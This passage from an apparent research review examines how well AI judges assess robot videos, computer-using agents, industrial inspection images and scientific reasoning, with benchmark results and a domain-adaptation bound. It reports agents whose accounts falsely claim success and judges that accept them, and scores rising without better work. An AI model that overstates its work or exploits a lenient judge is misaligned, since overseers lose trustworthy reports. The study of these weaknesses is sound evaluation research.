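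These examples come from one model, and other judges err in the opposite direction. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a model that generates robot video, evaluates GPT-5 as a judge on 100 real recordings, half of them successes. GPT-5 correctly identified 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. The paper concludes that this judge under-reports success, but that depends on the policy's true success rate. The judge would report 38% for a policy that succeeds half the time, but 15.6% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. The two errors cancel at a true success rate of about 23%, and below that the judge over-reports success.

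### Real and simulated recordings

FailBench includes 300 attempts from each of two simulated sources. The 13 judges rank in nearly the same order on real and simulated attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean identical orders. On average, the judges scored 1.3 points higher on the simulated attempts, which suggests that simulated pictures are not a serious obstacle for them.

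But the simulated attempts involve different tasks, policies and ways of failing from the real ones. A less familiar appearance could make judges less accurate, with easier tasks hiding the effect. Leaving out REASSEMBLE alone shrinks the average gap from 1.3 points to about 0.3. To isolate the effect of appearance, someone would need to show a judge the same attempts in both styles, for example by recreating real attempts in a simulator with every object in the same position.

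The high rank correlation also comes partly from including very weak judges, which are easy to tell from strong ones on both simulated and real tasks. On one simulated source, SimplerEnv, Qwen3-VL-8B came first with 0.79, ahead of Gemini at 0.72. On the real recordings, Gemini averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-VL-8B 0.68, so an engineer who chose a judge using SimplerEnv alone would have picked the worse one for real tasks.

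Navasardyan and colleagues also report less variation in simulation, with a variance of 0.0089 against 0.0135 for real recordings, and infer that simulators mask differences between judges. The averages in their results table do not support this. The variance of the 13 simulated averages is about 0.0089, but that of the 13 real averages is about 0.0074, so the judges differed slightly more in simulation.

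### Following an attempt as it happens

In FailBench, a judge gives one verdict per attempt. A judge used to provide rewards or raise alarms may also have to follow the attempt second by second, including when the robot undoes its own work. To test this, Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. The videos cover 52 tasks and five types of robot, and all the failures happened naturally. The labels record how much of the task is complete at each moment, and completion falls if, for example, the robot knocks over a shelf it has just filled. Other labels record whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task.

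The benchmark groups its hardest cases into four sets:

- **Action without effect:** the robot makes the right movements but nothing comes of them, as when it wipes a table and the stain remains.
- **Broken constraints:** the robot handles an object well but picks the wrong one, puts it in the wrong place or works in the wrong order.
- **Lost achievements:** the robot completes part of the task and later undoes it.
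- **Hidden evidence:** the camera does not fully show what decides the outcome, and in most cases another camera recorded the same attempt from a better angle.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges, including recent general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best were good at comparing finished attempts. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Of the tenth of all attempts that GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, 87% were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. The top tenth chosen by Robometer, a smaller specialised judge, were all complete. These results support using such judges to filter data.

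Tracking setbacks was much harder. The researchers showed the general-purpose models two frames a second apart and asked whether the later one was closer to the goal. Separately, they showed the models the whole sequence and asked for a completion percentage for every frame.

| Judge | Pairs: setbacks caught | Pairs: reported setbacks that were real | Sequence: setbacks caught | Sequence: reported setbacks that were real |
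|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36% | 33% | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 26% | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 29% | 20% | 69% |

An alarm based on pairs would miss most setbacks and raise about two false alarms for every real one. Showing the model the whole sequence makes its alarms more likely to be correct, but it then misses at least three in four setbacks.

The general-purpose models caught drops and failed releases more often than other setbacks, but they rarely detected when the robot put something in the wrong place. Of the 54 wrong placements, models shown pairs caught between 4% and 35%, and models shown the sequence caught at most 6%. Even the higher figures mean little, because no model reported a setback at these moments much more often than it did in general. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5 raises its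 score to full completion. Liang and colleagues explain that a wrong placement, unlike a drop, looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. Some specialised judges did better on wrong placements, but none caught more than half.

A common older test would not have revealed these problems. It checks whether a judge's scores rise during a successful video, so a judge that ignored the video and raised its score at every step would pass perfectly. In RRM-Bench-1K, about 90% of the changes in completion are increases, so a rule that always answers "progress" outscored half of the 18 specialised judges that used a single camera.

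### When the view is not enough

The hidden-evidence cases are a cleaner experiment than any comparison between sources, because two cameras recorded the same attempt and only the view differs. Of the 26 judges tested, 24 did worse with the poorer view. On a scale that averages performance on progress and setbacks, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 0.62 to 0.56 and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 0.56 to 0.49.

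In one successful attempt, the robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as the judge, gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the opener going in. A factory that filtered its data by the wrist-camera scores would discard this attempt.

The benchmark also includes 22 views that show none of the task. When shown pairs, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress on 55% to 99% of the changes in these videos. When shown the sequence, the models kept their scores nearly constant, which is reasonable when no progress is visible.

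None of the 27 judges had a way to report that the view was insufficient, partly because the test's instructions for pairs told the model to choose a direction even when the evidence was ambiguous. The result shows that the usual ways of questioning a judge don't allow "I can't tell" as an answer, but not whether GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 would give that answer at the right times if the prompt allowed it.

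### Judging video that no camera recorded

Researchers can also test a policy without a robot or a conventional simulator by using a *world model*, a video generator that predicts the next camera frames from earlier frames and the robot's actions. The policy chooses its actions based on the generated frames. There are no exact object positions to check, so a judge decides whether the video shows success.

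Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, built a system of this kind, later named WorldGym, with GPT-4o as the judge. Before using GPT-4o to judge generated video, they tested it on simulator and real-robot recordings with known outcomes. Navasardyan and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy on the real recordings was 0.89. These recordings were a favourable test, since GPT-4o averaged 0.69 in FailBench and scored at most 0.85 on any source there.

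Their check doesn't measure the judge's recalls on generated video, where an orange can disappear or one object can turn into another. This never happens in the recordings used for the check. The check also doesn't test whether the generated video is true to life. Wan and colleagues point out that a generated attempt needs two judgements, one of whether the policy succeeded and one of the video's fidelity. If a world model shows the factory's plug latching when the real plug would have jammed, a judge that accepts the attempt has judged the video correctly, but the factory still gets the wrong answer about its policy.

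Quevedo and colleagues measured the combined error of the world model and judge by running policies in the world model and in the LIBERO simulator. On a set of long tasks, one policy succeeded 47% of the time in the simulator, but the combined estimate was 16%. Across all tasks, the same policy with random noise added to its actions succeeded 9% of the time, but the estimate was 50%. The researchers attribute such overestimates to the world model, which they think is more likely to generate false successes when the actions are unlike its training data.

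A system with fixed recalls could not produce both results, because it would have to accept at most 30% of true failures to report 16% in the first case and at least 45% to report 50% in the second. This suggests that some part of the system got worse when the actions became unfamiliar, although the estimates are noisy, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.15. The figures don't separate faults in the generated video from faults in the judge's reading of it. The system did rank the three noisy versions of the policy in the right order.

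Later work has only partly separated the two sources of error. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) kept only clips that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly in the original simulator video, then had it judge generated versions of them. This removes cases the judge gets wrong even on clean video, but the paper acknowledges that its accuracy figures still mix video quality with judge reliability. *RoboWorld* (2026) offers more direct evidence of the judge's share of the error. Its generated wrist-camera views contain more visual faults than its other views, and the evaluation got worse when GPT-4o used them to score success. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), where GPT-4o's verdicts serve as the reward, the prompt warns that the video may contain artefacts but gives GPT-4o no way to tell which details are wrong.

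Labelling generated videos directly would measure how well a judge assesses them. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes a judge fine-tuned on generated attempts and reports close agreement with human ratings. Real trials are still needed to find out whether the robot would do what the video shows.

Many researchers still check their judges only on real recordings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) replaced WorldGym's judge with Claude Opus 5.5 and checked the new judge on 48 real attempts, 24 of them failures. With that few failures, a fail recall (the share of failures the judge catches) near 0.80 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't include any additional error from judging generated video.

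### Sorting the errors by kind of unfamiliarity

*Appearance shift* has the clearest effect in generated video, as the faulty wrist views in *RoboWorld* show. Du and colleagues' change of camera may be another example, though a new angle can also hide or reveal evidence. The effect in ordinary simulators is still unknown, because FailBench did not compare matching attempts.

*Missing evidence* is a common problem for judges. In RRM-Bench-1K, 36% of the camera views showed too little to judge the task fully, and nearly every judge did worse with these views. Missing evidence probably also caused some of the errors on REASSEMBLE, but we can't tell how many without human scores from the same videos.

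*Criterion shift* may explain some of the errors in FailBench, because its sources define success differently. An attempt from BotFails counts as a failure if any frame shows something abnormal. RH20T rates attempts from 0 to 9, and anything from 2 up counts as a success. Judges received the task instruction but not these rules. An engineer can also introduce such a shift by accident. In WorldGym, the judge is instructed to ignore which object is which when necessary, because the video has low resolution, so putting any object in the basket can count as success. A factory that used the same prompt to check whether a robot had picked the right connector could accept the wrong one.

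Wrong placements in RRM-Bench-1K are a different problem, because the instruction named the right destination and the judges failed to apply it. General-purpose models respond to changes in the stated goal. Liang and colleagues chose moments when only part of a task was complete, and had models score each one under both the full instruction and a narrower one covering only the completed part. The general-purpose models that saw the whole sequence gave more credit under the narrower instruction in 68% to 90% of cases. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a specialised judge, did so in only 29% to 38%.

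The evidence on *policy-induced shift* is weaker and more mixed. Du and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they replaced the agents in their simulated household, with a balanced accuracy of 85.0% on new agents and 83.4% on familiar ones. The noisy policies in WorldGym may be a counterexample, if the judge was at fault there. Neither FailBench nor RRM-Bench-1K trained a policy against a judge, which should produce the strongest shift of this kind.

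Some errors fit none of the four kinds. For example, Gemma reported an apple in an empty bowl even though the video showed the bowl, the instruction was clear and the task was an ordinary kitchen task. Making the footage look more like the model's training data would probably not have helped.

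## How well judges assess computer, industrial and scientific work

A judge of robot work has little evidence besides video. An agent that operates a computer also leaves a written log of what it intended and what it clicked, and a scientific agent may leave only text and code. These records give the judge more evidence, but they also include the agent's own claims of success.

### Judging computer-using agents

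*OSReward*, published in July 2026, is a broad test of such judges. Agents from four model families carried out tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and some attempts ran to 100 steps. Human annotators labelled 1,019 attempts, 440 of them as successes. Twenty-seven judges received the instruction, the agent's written thoughts and actions from every step, and the last five screenshots. The judges' prompt also included the annotators' less obvious rules, such as counting a correct answer as a failure if the agent guessed it.

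Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 89.7% of attempts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did so on 89.5%. The margin of error is about 2 points, which is too large to rank these three. The weakest judge scored 69.4%.

The best judges match the final human label about as often as two human annotators match each other on a first reading. Any two of the three annotators agreed 83% of the time before senior reviewers settled the disputed cases. The reviewers also discarded 109 attempts with quality problems. If all of those were disputed cases, two annotators agreed on about 89% of the remaining attempts.

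The benchmark's hard set contains 284 attempts, 70% of which are failures. Annotators had disagreed about most of the 284. Claude Opus 4.8 again came first, with 69.7% accuracy, but a judge that always answered "fail" would score the same. Balanced accuracy is 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.50 for the judge that always answers "fail". The average judge got 52% of the hard set right.

People might not do much better on these cases. When three annotators split two to one, at most two can match the final label, so annotators were right at most two-thirds of the time on the disputed attempts. The hard set is best read as a collection of failures that look like successes, and its scores don't predict how a judge will do on ordinary work.

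| Judge | Success recall, all | Fail recall, all | Success recall, hard set | Fail recall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 89% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 88% | 66% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 81% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 92% | 30% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 69% | 91% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 46% | 99% | 2% |

Across all the judges, false accepts outnumbered false rejections three to one, and the ratio was about two to one for the strongest. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left unfinished. This was not the leading error for GPT-5.2, although the researchers say it was for every judge. GPT-5.2's recalls imply that it rejected about 119 of the 440 successes and accepted only about 45 of the 579 failures.

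If 10% of attempts succeed, as in the earlier factory example, even Claude Opus 4.8 would let slightly more failures than successes into a training set. Per 1,000 attempts, it would accept about 91 successes and 100 failures. Qwen3-VL-30B would accept nearly all the successes and about 483 failures.

The judges were also poor at noticing side effects. For 439 of the successful attempts, the annotators recorded whether the agent had done something outside the task, such as briefly archiving an email or adding an item to a shopping cart. They found side effects in 59 attempts, though these were minor or the agent had undone them. Most judges gave nearly every run the top rating. GPT-5.5 was best at separating the attempts with side effects from those without, but its average recall across the two groups was 59%, where a judge that always gives the same rating would get 50%. An overseer would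 therefore need another way to find side effects.

### The agent's account and the screenshots

The researchers varied one part of the input at a time to find out which evidence the judges use. Replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point. Varying the number of screenshots between one and sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and by several times as much on web tasks.

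Individual verdicts changed more than the averages suggest. Removing the text reversed 22.7% of them, while changing the screenshots reversed 5% to 7%. Rerunning the same judge on the same input with some randomness reversed 6% to 9%, so changing the screenshots mattered no more than chance variation. Such reversals mostly cancel out in an average score, but they matter more when each verdict becomes a reward or a training label.

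The researchers conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, and that this is why they accept false claims of success. The ablation supports the first conclusion better than the second. Removing the text made the judges less accurate overall, but that average doesn't show whether they accepted more or fewer failures as successes. The text also contains evidence that the last few screenshots can't show, such as what the agent typed into a form twenty steps earlier. Removing the agent's thoughts but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so even the thoughts helped on balance. A sharper test would keep the whole record and replace only the closing claim of success with a neutral sentence.

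Other evidence does fit the researchers' explanation. On the hard set, judges were worse at catching failures where the agent misread the screen than planning failures, which are visible in the text. In one attempt, the task required the command "git status", and the agent's account sounded complete, but the command never appeared in the terminal. In another, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, although the formula returned zero from data that were plainly not zero. The prompt warned every judge that the agent's history might wrongly claim success, but this general warning was evidently not enough.

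Running the judges differently helped only a little. More reasoning added 2.8 points for a weak judge and 0.4 for one of the strongest. A majority vote among the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point, because the three tended to make the same mistakes. On 99% of attempts, at least one of the pooled judges was right, but benefiting from this would require knowing which judge to believe. A judge that accepts everything and a judge that rejects everything would together reach 100% on the same measure.

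Further training made a small judge less lenient. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 examples labeled by agreement among stronger judges, then trained it further on cases it found difficult, most of them false successes. On the hard set, its fail recall rose from 14% to 58%, while its success recall fell from 98% to 66%. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on the hard set and from 0.79 to 0.86 on the full set. The model, called OS-Shepherd-9B, could still have learned mistakes that all the stronger judges shared. Its main advantage is price, as a modest training run that needs 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

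### Agreement with other benchmarks' scoring code

The same researchers compared judges with the hand-written scoring code of three existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the code nearly 90% of the time on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, about 84% on WebArena's websites and about 75% on OSWorld's desktop tasks. Every judge agreed with the code most on AndroidWorld and least on OSWorld, so the platform affected agreement more than the choice of judge did.

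In 88% of the disagreements on OSWorld, a judge accepted an attempt that the scoring code had rejected. This looks like the leniency that human labels revealed, but some of the code's rejections were probably wrong, since the audit described earlier found that scoring code sometimes rejects acceptable work. When a judge correctly accepts such work, it counts here as a false accept, so agreement with the code probably understates the judges' accuracy.

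Agreement on OSWorld fell from 76% to 57% when tasks ran past 16 steps, and judges accepted more attempts that the code had failed. The researchers think this is because five closing screenshots can't confirm everything a long task required. That may be right, but supplying up to sixteen didn't help on their own benchmark. Perhaps no screenshot in these attempts showed the deciding evidence, such as the contents of a saved file. Longer tasks may also give the agent, the judge and the scoring code more chances to go wrong.

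In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five judge models much less evidence, only the instruction and the final screenshot, and compared their verdicts with those of the scoring code in three desktop benchmarks. GPT-4o agreed with the code on 91% of tasks in macOSWorld, 77% in OSWorld and 71% in Windows Agent Arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 89%, 79% and 75%, and the weakest model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, on 82%, 68% and 66%. All five models did best on macOSWorld and worst on Windows Agent Arena.

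Sumyk and Kosovan attribute the differences to how complex and varied the environments are. The mix of successes and failures could also contribute, because the scores are plain accuracies, which depend on that mix. The researchers acknowledge that evidence is sometimes missing, because some tasks depend on hidden system state or on changes no longer visible on the final screen.

Neither panel includes today's strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, which may well do better. The newest judges in *OSReward* are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lead the older panel in *CUAAudit*. The size of any improvement is hard to guess from earlier releases. Balanced accuracy on the hard set rose from 68.6% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 69.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, released three months later, a difference well within the margin of error.

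### Industrial inspection

Inspecting a part differs from judging an agent. An inspection model looks at a finished object, usually in a single photograph, and reports whether it has a defect. It has no instruction to compare with the result and no sequence of actions to follow. It could find every scratch on the factory's connector and still miss that the robot had plugged it into the wrong socket. But both jobs require seeing small physical details, which is where the robot judges did worst.

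Inspection images are unlike most photographs on the web. A turbine blade or circuit board fills the frame, the camera may record infrared instead of visible light, and the part that matters can be tiny. In *InspectVLM*, Wallace, Corley and Lwowski (2025) studied drone photographs of wind turbines, solar farms and roofs, including turbine cracks that are barely visible. Their model shrinks every image to 768 by 768 pixels. If a drone photograph were 4,000 pixels wide, a crack four pixels across would shrink to less than one pixel, so the image would lose evidence the model needs, in addition to looking unfamiliar.

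The categories are narrow too. A dark spot might be a defect on one product and part of the design on another, so general knowledge of what objects look like isn't enough to identify defects. Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026), in *GenAU*, explain that manufacturers also want to know where the defect is, what type it is and why it counts as one. They point out that "zero-shot" in this field usually means training a model on labelled defects from one set of products and then testing it on other products, some of whose defect types are new. A high zero-shot score may therefore come from a model with plenty of inspection training rather than a pretrained judge used without further training.

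Wallace and colleagues first tested three vision-language models without such training. On a standard 0-to-100 measure of locating cracks, the models scored 0, 3.1 and 4.5. They then fine-tuned one of the models, Florence-2, on 292,341 inspection images with expert labels, and compared the result, InspectVLM, with conventional vision networks that were each built for a single task. In the table below, precision is the share of reported items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the model reports.

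| Task | Conventional: precision | Conventional: recall | InspectVLM: precision | InspectVLM: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging images that contain a defect | 62% | 59% | 74% | 90% |
| Locating cracks | 46% | 44% | 17% | 20% |
| Locating components to count them | 37% | 69% | 34% | 61% |

InspectVLM was better at deciding whether an image contained a defect but much worse at finding small cracks. It often drew a box around most of the image or marked a crack where there was none. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the model represents positions too coarsely and, unlike the conventional detector, cannot examine an image at several scales.

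In the counting tests, InspectVLM found 92% of solar panels in regular rows, about the same as the conventional network, but it found 49% of equipment scattered across roofs, compared with the network's 74%. The model could fill in panels along a row even where shadows or other objects partly hid them, apparently because it had learned how such rows continue. A judge that relies on learned patterns in the same way might report what usually happens instead of what the camera shows.

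Training also led Florence-2 to answer "yes" to every question about whether an image contained a defect, starting from the fourth pass through the training data. Wallace and colleagues blame a combination of fixed question wording, only two possible answers, unbalanced labels and repetitive examples. Florence-2 has only 232 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so today's large general-purpose judges may not have the same weaknesses.

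Larger models recognise objects much better than they recognise defects. *InspectorGPT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on MMAD, a benchmark that combines four inspection datasets. The general-purpose models received a photograph of the part to inspect and one of a sound part for comparison. GPT-4o identified the object correctly 95% of the time but distinguished defective parts from sound ones only 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% and 71%. Like the computer-use tests, this one did not include the newest models.

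Chen and colleagues also found that training a model to reason about defects can make it worse at detecting them. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which told defective parts from sound ones 70.5% of the time. Training on examples of step-by-step comparison lowered this to 67.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back up to only 69.6%. But the same training raised the model's average score on questions about the object and the defect's type, position and cause from 72.5% to 84.7%. Two inspection models from other groups, OmniAD and JUDO, also detected defects less accurately than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scoring 68.8% and 64.5%.

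Fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy at detecting defects both with and without written reasoning, and the written reasoning seems to have limited the damage. When the researchers ran the same training with bare answers instead, accuracy fell to 52.7%, barely better than guessing. This casts doubt on their view that the reasoning objective was to blame. Training the model to mark the exact pixels of each defect raised its detection accuracy to 79.1% but made its explanations worse. The final InspectorGPT blends the weights of the two trained versions and scores 73.9% on detection and 83.8% on the other questions.

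Including a photograph of a sound part for comparison added about 8 points. A version that Chen and colleagues trained and tested without one reached 65.8%. The photograph made no difference on a dataset where a defect can be a wrong arrangement of sound parts, because one correct example doesn't show which other arrangements are allowed. In the connector factory, a photograph of a properly latched plug might help the judge, but it would not show how far the plug may tilt before it counts as badly seated.

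InspectorGPT has some of the strongest recent zero-shot results. It averaged 86.9% on four further datasets that were not used in its training, compared with 83.2% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy varied widely between datasets. On DAGM, a set of surface-inspection images, both models scored about 95%. On metal parts, InspectorGPT scored 72%, the untrained model 68%, and the best competing model in the comparison 73%. Because these figures are plain accuracies, they also depend on each dataset's mix of sound and defective parts. "Zero-shot" here means that InspectorGPT had no training on the product, but it still relies on comparison with a photograph of a sound part.

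### Judging scientific work

Judges have come closest to experts when assessing formulas and written arguments. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 118 research problems and asked for formulas that explain the data. A computer can measure how well a formula predicts new observations, but a formula that fits well may not make scientific sense. In a nuclear-physics problem, for example, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

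The researchers therefore used language models for three further judgements. GPT-4.1 decided whether a formula that a model had written from memory had the same form as the published one. GPT-5.4-mini checked whether each proposed law met a list of requirements drawn from the literature, for example that a quantity must never be negative. In a separate test with simulated data, GPT-5.4-mini compared the agent's formula with the hidden formula that had generated the data and rated the match on a five-level scale. It could run code in both tasks to see how a formula behaved.

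Five experts labelled 135 items for each kind of judgement without seeing the judge's answer. Agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa. The judge's agreement with the experts' majority view was 0.77 for remembered formulas, 0.82 for the requirements and 0.84 for the hidden formulas. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 for remembered formulas, 0.82 to 0.91 for the requirements and 0.74 to 0.90 for the hidden formulas.

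This comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority of five is steadier than any one expert. The judge's kappa with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, which still overlaps with the experts' agreement with each other. On the list of requirements, the judge was at the bottom of the human range. Huang and colleagues also chose the sample to cover clear and borderline cases evenly, so the figures don't measure how often the judge is right on typical work.

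The judge did not need to be as capable as the agents it assessed. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 43% when recovering hidden formulas as an agent, compared with 72% for GPT-6. GPT-5.4-mini could still grade such formulas about as well as experts because it could see the answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), a chemistry study, produced a more mixed result. Agents had five simulated experiments to identify which of 20 mechanisms governed a reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 read the agents' written reasoning and scored several aspects of it as 0, 1 or 2, following a written rubric. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the same texts on two of those aspects: whether the agent predicted what each mechanism would do in the next experiment, and whether the experiment it proposed would distinguish the mechanisms.

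On predictions, the judges' rank correlations with the two experts were 0.59 and 0.72, and the experts' correlation with each other was 0.65. On experiment design, the judges' correlations with the experts were 0.41 and 0.54, while the experts' correlation with each other was 0.73. The confidence intervals overlap, so the shortfall could be partly chance. The only experiment designs in the sample that both judges had scored 0 were written by the judge models themselves, and the researchers excluded the models' own texts from this check, so it doesn't show whether the judges recognise really bad designs.

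Averaging over many texts hides some of this disagreement. When Kuroki and colleagues compared average scores for the ten agents, the judges' correlations with the experts on experiment design rose to 0.58 and 0.82. A judge can thus be useful for ranking agents even when its scores for single attempts are too noisy to serve as rewards.

### Does a good answer key explain the agreement?

One explanation for these results is that judges match experts when they have a rubric, a reference answer and a complete written record. The table compares the five judgements on these three points, and all five had a written rubric or rule. The first three rows give kappa and the last two give rank correlations for single texts, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

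| Judgement | Reference answer | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula matches the published one | Yes | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Law meets scientific requirements | No | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Formula matches the hidden one | Yes | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Predictions are specific to each mechanism | No | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Experiment distinguishes the mechanisms | No | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.73 |

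Judges can do well without a reference answer. Without one, they did about as well as experts on predictions and nearly as well on scientific requirements. The best judges of computer-using agents also had no reference answer, and they agreed with the final human labels about as often as annotators agreed with each other.

Giving judges a rubric isn't enough either. The chemistry judges had a rubric for experiment design, along with the definitions of all 20 mechanisms, the results so far and the agent's full reasoning. In the customer-service study described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had the company's policy and still gave failing grades to most of the episodes that people considered entirely correct.

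A better, narrower explanation is that judges do well when they can check the criterion directly against the record. A judge can read a text to see whether it contains a prediction for each mechanism, and a judge that can run code can calculate whether a formula can go negative. But to decide whether an experiment would distinguish between two mechanisms, the judge has to work out what the chemicals would do. In one example, the agent suggested adding some of the reaction's product to find out whether the catalyst's activation was reversible. The agent had identified the right question, but adding product doesn't directly test it. A reader who looked only for a connection between the question and the plan could easily give the plan full marks.

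This explanation rests largely on one weak result from two chemists, and the studies differ in their models, subjects and measures. A direct test would have the same judge score the same items with and without the rubric, the reference answer and parts of the record. Huang and colleagues come fairly close with GPT-5.4-mini, the same model that graded like an expert when it had an answer key. They had it choose the best of 20 formulas it had proposed, using the task description and the training data but no list of requirements or new observations. It judged its own work poorly under these conditions, and its choices captured only a small part of the improvement available among the 20. However, choosing is harder than grading against a list, and the researchers identified the best formula with data the model never saw.

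The chemistry study also shows how a score can improve while the work stays the same. When Kuroki and colleagues explicitly told agents to go through the steps the rubric covers, the average prediction score rose for all nine agents. Their rate of finding the right mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. The judges read the plan for each experiment but had no measure of how much the experiment revealed.

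That gap would be wider in a physical laboratory. In these studies the agent's work is text and code, so the judge can see nearly all of it. But a laboratory robot's log might record that it added five millilitres of a reagent when the pipette had drawn up mostly air. A judge reading the log would accept the step even with a perfect rubric, and only measuring the liquid would show that it had failed.

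## Retraining the judge with simulated and varied data

If a recording shows what decided whether an attempt succeeded and the judge still misjudges it, engineers can *fine-tune* the judge, which means training it further on examples from the new environment. This requires many labelled attempts, including failures, which are scarce. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guardian* that most robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations, and that letting robots fail in order to film them is slow and unsafe. A simulator can produce failures quickly and label them automatically.

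### How the training works

In the connector factory, the engineers would start by modelling the plug, socket and latch in a simulator and writing a script that seats the plug. They need to include the latch because without it the judge could learn only about the plug's depth. The code that labels each attempt must apply the factory's own rule to the latch's position.

Next, they alter the script to create failures. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) built a tool called FailGen to do this when training their judge, *AHA*. FailGen takes a successful simulated attempt, described by the main positions the gripper passes through, and changes it in one of seven ways. The gripper may fail to close, loosen its grip partway through the task, move to the wrong position, rotate to the wrong angle, skip a rotation, do the steps in the wrong order or handle the wrong object. A changed attempt may still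 succeed, as when a plug starts slightly off centre but still goes in, so the simulator's success check identifies which changes cause a failure.

The engineers then use domain randomisation to vary the colours, lighting, camera position and clutter in the attempts. Successes and failures need the same variation, or the judge may learn that odd lighting means failure. The engineers should also discard any view that hides the latch, because training on it would reward the judge for guessing.

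He and Xu trace the visual version of the method to a 2017 experiment that randomised training images for an object detector, which, like a judge, only interprets images. The detector trained entirely on synthetic pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

More variation is not always enough. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot whose policy transferred to hardware only after researchers improved their model of its motors and randomised only what remained uncertain. The factory could likewise measure its camera's real position first, then vary the simulated position only slightly. Tao and Choi's (2026) review of industrial vision, *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real*, found that rendering more images did not by itself close the gap between simulation and reality, and that a small set of real images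 could matter more. They add that design files may leave out wear, deformation and manufacturing tolerances, all of which could affect a plastic latch.

Finally, the engineers fine-tune the judge to match the simulator's labels and test it on labelled real recordings. They often freeze the part of the judge that processes images and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They should also test the original judge on the same recordings to see whether the training helped.

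### How a judge differs from a policy

Sim-to-real training usually produces a policy, whose errors can compound. If a robot grips a plug a millimetre too far left, the next image shows the plug tilted, which the policy's training may not have covered, so its next action is likely to be worse. A judge that reads finished recordings doesn't have this problem, because a wrong verdict on one recording doesn't change what the next one shows.

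That protection disappears when the judge's verdict controls something, such as a robot's training. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), who developed the judge *ROBOMETER*, tried using another fine-tuned judge, RoboReward, to train a robot arm. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The training program then ended the attempt as a success, which strengthened the wrong behaviour. A judge used for training therefore needs to learn from examples of the odd things a policy does while learning, as well as from tidy scripted mistakes.

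### What the theory says

The bound introduced earlier, which Ben-David and colleagues proved, shows what this kind of training can achieve. Let h be a judge that answers yes or no, and let e_sim(h) and e_real(h) be its error rates in simulation and in the factory. Then

e_real(h) ≤ e_sim(h) + ½d + λ.

The last two terms, for how much the domains differ and for the combined error of the best single judge for both, are

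d = 2 × the largest value, over pairs of judges h and h′, of |P_sim(h ≠ h′) − P_real(h ≠ h′)|

λ = the smallest value, over judges h, of e_sim(h) + e_real(h).

So d is large if two judges could agree on nearly every simulated attempt and still disagree on many real ones. We would then learn little about either judge's verdicts in the factory from their agreement in simulation.

The proof has three steps and uses two facts from *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021). Let h* be the judge with the lowest combined error.

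1. When h is wrong about a real attempt, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So e_real(h) ≤ e_real(h*) + P_real(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of d, P_real(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_sim(h ≠ h*) + ½d.
3. When h and h* disagree about a simulated attempt, one of them is wrong. So P_sim(h ≠ h*) ≤ e_sim(h) + e_sim(h*).

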